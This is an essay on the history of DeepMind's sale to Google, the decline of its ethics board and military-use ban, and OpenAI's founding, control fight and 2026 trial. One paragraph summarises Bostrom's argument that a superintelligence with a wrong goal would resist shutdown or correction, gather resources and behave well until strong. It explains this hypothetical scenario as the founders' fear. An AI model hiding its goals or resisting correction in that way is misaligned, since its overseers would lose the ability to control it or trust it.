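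Mallaby gives a different reason for Hassabis turning Zuckerberg down. After talking to him, Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg couldn't see why AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Mallaby also describes a third bidder, Musk, who tried to buy DeepMind early in 2014, "allegedly to safeguard it for humanity". The founders chose Google. A year later Musk was still bitter and called Hassabis an evil genius, citing his past work on a computer game called *Evil Genius*.

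The newspaper's explanation, that Facebook refused the conditions, accounts for why the founders rejected Facebook but not for why they preferred Google to Musk, who said he wanted to buy the company to make it safe. The LessWrong reviewer thinks computing power decided the matter, because Google could credibly promise enough of it, whereas Musk might not have been able to raise the money without Thiel's support. This is partly the reviewer's inference, since Mallaby says little about why the founders rejected Musk, and other accounts disagree about which buyer offered more autonomy. But it explains why the founders chose Google over both rivals, and it is consistent with DeepMind already being short of money.

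Musk's bid for DeepMind became widely known only in 2023, two years after *Genius Makers* was published. Metz and his colleagues had less excuse for leaving it out of their article that December. They write that Musk was unhappy when Google bought the company, and a reader would think he was merely an investor who had lost his influence.

The reviewer adds that OpenAI and Anthropic later showed that an independent AI company could raise enough money, though with difficulty. Both are imperfect examples because they still depended on large companies. OpenAI took billions from Microsoft, and Anthropic took billions from Amazon and Google.

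Mallaby is a useful check on Metz, but the two are not independent sources when they agree, because both interviewed Hassabis. Mallaby also makes small mistakes, such as writing "Oxford's Future of Life Institute" when he means the Future of Humanity Institute, though the reviewer who caught this thought the book carefully researched on the whole.

### The ethics board

The board first met on 14 August 2015, in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX, his rocket company. Metz and his colleagues learned this from three people familiar with the meeting. Musk and Page attended, about a month after they had quarrelled over AI at Musk's birthday party. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, also attended.

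By the end of the year Musk and Hoffman were backing OpenAI, a new rival to DeepMind. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was angry because he had invited them in good faith and they had used what they heard of DeepMind's plans "to double-cross him". This is Hassabis's side of the story. He probably should have expected as much from Musk, who had tried to buy the company the year before and resented losing it.

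The board had problems beyond the choice of Musk. A board judging AGI needs members who understand the technology and don't work for its owner, and in 2015 many such people were potential competitors. The founders also had little power to enforce the condition. Google had bought the whole company, and if it ignored the board, the founders could protest or resign.

### The attempt to become independent again

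For years after the sale, DeepMind's managers tried to negotiate more independence from Google. Mallaby describes considerable tension around 2017 between Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, who had succeeded Page as Google's chief executive and cared more about the near future. One proposal was to give DeepMind nonprofit status, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*.

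Google ended the talks in April 2021, a month after *Genius Makers* came out, so Metz could not have known how they would end. Parmy Olson broke the story in The Wall Street Journal in May and discussed it on a podcast (Audioboom, *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy*, 2021).

Hassabis told his staff on a video call that the effort was over. He also said that an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off DeepMind talks*. Suleyman, who had moved to Google by then, was a member. The Verge identified the board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council and noted that Olson's report did not mention the status of the original board. DeepMind replied that it had explored different structures over the years and still had "operational autonomy".

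That may have been true of its daily work. But the founders had asked for a board independent of Google, and a council of Google executives does not meet that condition, however conscientious its members are.

Two years later, in April 2023, DeepMind ceased to be a separate company when Google merged it with Google Brain, its own deep learning group, where Hinton worked. In a message to staff, Hassabis recalled that AGI had seemed like science fiction in 2010 and said that AI was now advancing exponentially (Google DeepMind, 2023). In *Genius Makers* he had wanted to use the calm years to prepare, but after OpenAI released ChatGPT he told Mallaby, "This is wartime".

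### The ban on military use

When Metz finished the book, the condition on military use seemed to be holding up better than the board. In 2018 Google dropped a military contract after its employees protested, and that June it published principles for all its AI work that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. A month later DeepMind and its three founders signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

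The 2014 condition banned every military use, but only of DeepMind's technology. Google's principles applied to the whole company but allowed military work that did not involve weapons, and the pledge was narrower still. After 2018, people at Google could cite the newer promises as evidence that the company had strict rules, even though neither was as strict as the condition DeepMind had obtained in the sale.

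On 4 February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the announcement that removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from Google's principles. An interviewer later reminded him of the promise made at the sale, said that militaries including those of the United States and Israel were now buying DeepMind's technology, and asked whether he had compromised. Hassabis said he had not. He argued that Google needed to work with governments because the world had become more dangerous and no one could assume that democratic values would win. "Nothing's changed about our principles", he added, saying they had always required the benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

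In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, a former research scientist at the company, quotes this answer and rejects it. He argues that people commit to a principle in advance so they can't talk themselves out of it later, and that a promise to weigh benefits against harms rules nothing out. He is right that the principles had changed, since Google had removed two bans from them. That doesn't settle whether Google should have removed the bans, and Hassabis's point about the danger from authoritarian states deserves an answer. Turner answers that Google could have supplied democratic governments for some purposes and refused others.

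Turner tried to get such limits with a 25-page proposal that would have required human control over each use of force and forbidden AI profiling of people not already under investigation. On 1 April 2026 he sent it to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. According to Turner, they never did. Later that month, at a London event for Mallaby's book, Hassabis said that getting AGI "safely over the line for humanity" was much more important than the commercial race (Ahmed 2026, *Forget the chatbot wars*).

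Reports of Google's deal with the Pentagon appeared about two weeks after that event. The deal allowed the Pentagon to use Google's AI on classified work for "any lawful government purpose". The contract states that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Turner considers the restrictions non-binding, and it is hard to see how Google could enforce them without a veto.

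Turner wrote his account after losing the argument and leaving, and he asks readers to discount his descriptions of private conversations, which they can't check. But the contract terms come from press reports, and he includes evidence on the other side. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, so some of its safeguards still worked. However, reviewers need to know what a project is for, and Google may never find that out for classified work under the new contract.

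On 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The 2014 condition no longer holds in practice, though Google has not explained when, or whether, it formally ended the condition.

Some DeepMind staff have taken the military use of their work more seriously than the contract required. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, interviewed Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned that October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power more efficiently through the electrical grid, and had considered it a "dream company".

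## Musk's fears and the creation of OpenAI

Elon Musk says he invested in DeepMind because what it was building alarmed him, and helped found OpenAI because he did not trust Google with that technology. Much of this is true, but private emails and a 2026 trial have added many details he usually leaves out, including how hard he fought to control OpenAI himself.

### From Mars to *Superintelligence*

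In 2012 Hassabis and Musk talked in the canteen of Musk's rocket factory. Musk said that a colony on Mars would protect humanity from disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that it would not protect anyone from superintelligent machines, which could follow people there. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk was speechless because he had never thought of this danger. Hao (2025) tells the same story in *Empire of AI*, a history of OpenAI, and says that Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind to keep an eye on it. Both accounts presumably come from Musk or Hassabis.

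The chapter "Anti-Hype" in *Genius Makers* takes its title quotation from Musk, who said that Larry Page "could produce something evil by accident." Musk made the remark to Ashlee Vance, whose biography of him came out in May 2015. He thought that Page, a close friend, meant well, and that this was part of the problem, because Page assumed machines would always do as they were told.

By then Musk had also read *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. He recommended it on Twitter that August and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at MIT that developing AI was "summoning the demon".

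Bostrom argues that a machine as good as people at AI research could help to improve itself. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next, so it might go from human level to far beyond it in months or even days. Such a machine might not want what people want, because intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, even one as pointless as making paperclips. Most goals would give it the same reasons to stop people from switching it off or changing its goal, and to gather money, energy and computers. A superintelligence with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have a reason to resist correction, and probably the ability. Testing it earlier might not help, because a weak machine with a bad goal would do best by behaving well until it was strong. Bostrom concludes that people must learn to control such a machine before they build one.

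The claim about speed is the easiest to doubt, because improvements may get harder to find as fast as the machine gets better at finding them. Slower progress would give people more time to notice a bad goal, though the machine would still have a reason to hide it.

Many leading researchers thought the worry was premature. Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google Brain and then led research at Baidu, said in 2015 that he didn't work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Mark Zuckerberg called Musk's fears "hysterical", according to a message a New York Times journalist sent to Musk's office in 2016.

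Ng's reply is about timing, but Bostrom's argument does not require superintelligence to be near. When to start work on controlling it depends on how long that work will take. If it is quick, people can wait until the machines are close, but if it takes decades they can't, and in 2015 nobody knew how long it would take. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, later said that some experts dismissed the problem because they "don't really believe that they'll build AGI".

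In January 2015, people hopeful about AI and people worried about it met at a conference in Puerto Rico. *The Scouts*, an episode of *The Last Invention*, a podcast on the history of AI, places Hassabis and Sutskever among the hopeful and Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Musk among the worried. Musk pledged $10 million for research on AI safety, according to a summary of the series. By the end of the year he was backing a laboratory that intended to build AI.

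### The quarrel with Larry Page

Musk attributes the change to a quarrel with Page. Metz and colleagues place it on the first night of Musk's three-day 44th birthday party, at a Napa Valley resort in July 2015. Beside a fire pit, Page told Musk that people would eventually merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources until the best one won. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page finally called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. Musk later called the insult "the last straw".

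Musk told the story again under oath on 28 April 2026. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'", he said, according to Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026). Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes him as saying that he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page thought this would be fine as long as the AI survived. Metz and his colleagues, who had sources besides Musk, report nothing this extreme from Page.

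More than 30 guests were at the party, some moved closer to listen, and two people who were there spoke to the reporters. Max Tegmark, a physicist who helped organise the Puerto Rico conference, also witnessed the argument and described it in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), so there is little doubt that it happened or that Page used the word. None of these accounts quotes Page's own version, though Tegmark comes closest to giving his side. He recalls Page arguing that life would have to become digital to spread through the galaxy, and worrying that paranoia about AI would delay this. A person can hold that view and still care whether humans go extinct.

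The date is less certain. Musk also placed the conversation in 2015 when he testified, according to Roytburg, but Hao puts the party in 2013. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk also gives 2013, according to a Business Insider article that a reader quotes in a comment on *OpenAI Email Archives*, a LessWrong collection of the founders' emails. Musk and Page may have had several such arguments, since Musk has said he used to stay at Page's house and talk about AI safety late into the night.

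Neither date supports Musk's claim that OpenAI exists because of the insult. Sam Altman proposed the laboratory to him on 25 May 2015, and on 24 June Musk answered a fuller plan with "Agree on all". If the party was in July 2015, the project was already under way. If it was in 2013, Musk took two years to act on the insult. The quarrel may well have made him keener on the project.

Musk and the reporters who covered him also disagree about when his friendship with Page ended. Metz and his colleagues write that the two men stopped speaking soon after the party. Musk testified that Page refused to speak to him again after he recruited Sutskever from Google to OpenAI. If Musk is right, their argument about the future of humanity did not end the friendship.

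### The founding

Altman was then president of Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups. In his May email he wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and researchers would be paid as they would be at a start-up. In June he added that a board of five, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, could decide what was "for the good of the world" when this wasn't obvious.

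That summer Altman invited Musk and several researchers to dinner at the Rosewood, a Silicon Valley hotel. Musk arrived late, Hao writes, and years later complained in a lawsuit that Altman had echoed his views on AI to win his trust. Brockman, the former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took on much of the hiring.

Sutskever was the most important recruit because of his work with Hinton. On 11 December, the day they announced OpenAI, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers". Musk asked whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes", and Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word. The founding researchers had accepted salaries of $175,000, which OpenAI raised by $100,000 the day after the launch. Facebook had verbally offered one of them, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year. The researchers also received Y Combinator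 stock, but people who take such large pay cuts usually believe in the project.

Altman proposed the nonprofit form, and Musk had doubts about it. In November 2015 Musk wrote that an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better. He objected partly to paying a nonprofit's staff in another company's stock, so his objection does not prove that he wanted to make money from OpenAI. According to Quartz (2026), he said in court, "I could have started it as a for profit and I chose not to", but the choice was not his alone.

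Altman also said the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. On paper this was stronger than DeepMind's arrangement, because OpenAI's board would govern the organisation itself and not depend on an owner's goodwill.

The name OpenAI also suggested that the lab would share its work. Musk's draft of the announcement promised to spread AI "as broadly as possible", and he told the jury that he had wanted "an open-source nonprofit", the opposite of Google. But three weeks after the launch, someone whose name is redacted in the court papers sent him an article questioning whether AI should be open. It came from Slate Star Codex, the blog at the centre of Metz's later dispute with the Rationalists. Sutskever explained to his colleagues that if AI could improve itself very quickly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing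 everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to success. "Open" meant that everyone should benefit, he wrote, and it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing was useful for now because it attracted recruits. Musk replied "Yup" to this message five minutes later.

Sutskever's reasoning is hard to fault if one accepts Bostrom's premises. The founders did not hide it completely, since Brockman prepared a milder version for a Wired fact-checker in March 2016. Musk had agreed with Sutskever's reasoning, which weakens his later complaint that OpenAI abandoned its openness.

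### The fight for control

By the summer of 2017 the founders thought a nonprofit could not raise enough money. OpenAI was training programs to play the video game Dota 2 and had found that progress depended on running much larger experiments. In July Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI needed to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that it could probably build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. Brockman, whom Musk had already told that the nonprofit form might no longer be right, proposed a for-profit company starting in 2018.

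OpenAI (2024) published these exchanges in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* to answer his lawsuit. The company naturally chose emails that helped its case, but many of the most damaging words are Musk's own. He asked for more than half the shares and to be chief executive. His investment round would carry the right to appoint four directors, and the other three founders would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", because the board would grow to 12 or 16 members and leave him with about a quarter of the votes.

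His own rules made that promise hard to rely on. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two could keep a newcomer out. With four of the seven seats, Musk could have stopped the board from growing and kept his majority for as long as he liked.

Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted Musk's terms, but on 20 September they wrote to him that the terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They said they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, so it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator. In the same letter, they told Altman they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motive.

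Musk replied within minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he said, he was a fool paying for them to create a start-up. His suspicion had some basis. In 2017 Brockman had written in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", and by the time of the trial his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Brockman testified that Musk stormed out of a meeting in 2017 after the others refused him absolute control. "I actually thought he was going to hit me", he said, according to TechCentral.ie's *Musk 'was going to hit me,' OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026).

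Musk next suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, but the team did not want to work there. He left in February 2018. In 2023, four people told Metz and his colleagues that Musk had planned to take over the laboratory, make it commercial and join it to Tesla. The emails confirm most of that, but they also show that Brockman and Sutskever wanted a company too. The founders split mainly over who would run it.

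That December Musk put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant at "0%. Not 1%" and said it needed billions of dollars a year immediately. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their money, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion later that year.

### The trial

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying the nonprofit mission, and Microsoft of helping them. He asked for up to $134 billion and Altman's removal. The trial opened in Oakland in April 2026. On 18 May the nine jurors decided in less than two hours that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI had argued that any harm to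 Musk took place before the cut-off dates, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim.

The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about time limits and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise to Musk. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. For a historian, the old emails are more useful than the verdict, and more useful than the testimony, which came from people with billions of dollars at stake.

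### Who founded OpenAI, and why

The publisher of Metz's book describes OpenAI as "a new lab founded by Silicon Valley kingpin Elon Musk". Wired ran Metz's 2016 article on the lab under a similar headline, "Inside OpenAI, Elon Musk's Wild Plan to Set Artificial Intelligence Free".

Musk's contribution was large. The others planned to announce $100 million in funding, but he told them to say $1 billion and promised to cover whatever nobody else gave. He pressed them to pay whatever it took to hire good researchers, and offered to call any who were undecided. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) credits him with largely drafting the mission. That is fair for the wording, since Altman kept Musk's opening sentence, but Altman's June plan had already proposed using AI to empower individuals.

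Musk gave far less money than he promised. According to Chaedrol (2026), he conceded under oath in *Musk v. Altman* that he had contributed about $38 million. OpenAI's own figures, in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), are less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, so even as a funder he provided less than a third of the total. Altman had the idea and brought the group together, Brockman did much of the hiring, and Sutskever gave the laboratory its scientific standing. The publisher's phrase is unfair to these three, and "co-founded by Elon Musk" would have been accurate.

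Rivalry with Google is the best explanation of why OpenAI exists, and fear of AI explains why the rivalry seemed so urgent. Fear alone does not explain the choice to build a laboratory, since Musk could have gone on paying for safety research, and in June 2015 he and Altman were also discussing a public letter on regulation. They chose a laboratory because they believed that somebody would build AGI anyway and did not want it to be Google. Musk's fear looks genuine, because he also expressed it in private. In February 2016 he wrote to Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, described Hassabis as a constant figure of fear among OpenAI's leaders.

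Ambition explains the events of 2017 better than those of 2015. Musk and Altman each wanted to be chief executive, and Musk's demand for control is hard to reconcile with his stated aim of preventing any one person from controlling AI. He might answer that he trusted himself more than the alternatives, but everyone else in the negotiation presumably felt the same way about themselves.

### What came too late for the book

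Dario Amodei, who was present when OpenAI began, led its work on GPT-3. He thought the Microsoft deal was making the lab too commercial. Five people told Metz and his colleagues that Amodei and some coworkers asked the board to push Altman out. When that failed, they left. In 2021 about 15 of them founded Anthropic, which they intended to run with much tighter controls.

Altman had proposed OpenAI so that Google would not develop advanced AI first. Seven years later, in November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, Mallaby writes that the company rushed the release because of a false rumour that Anthropic, a laboratory founded by former OpenAI staff, was about to release something similar. Until then, the companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models.

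Musk started a competitor, xAI, in March 2023. At the trial he argued that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people who wanted to make money from it. He later acknowledged that xAI is for-profit, as Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported.
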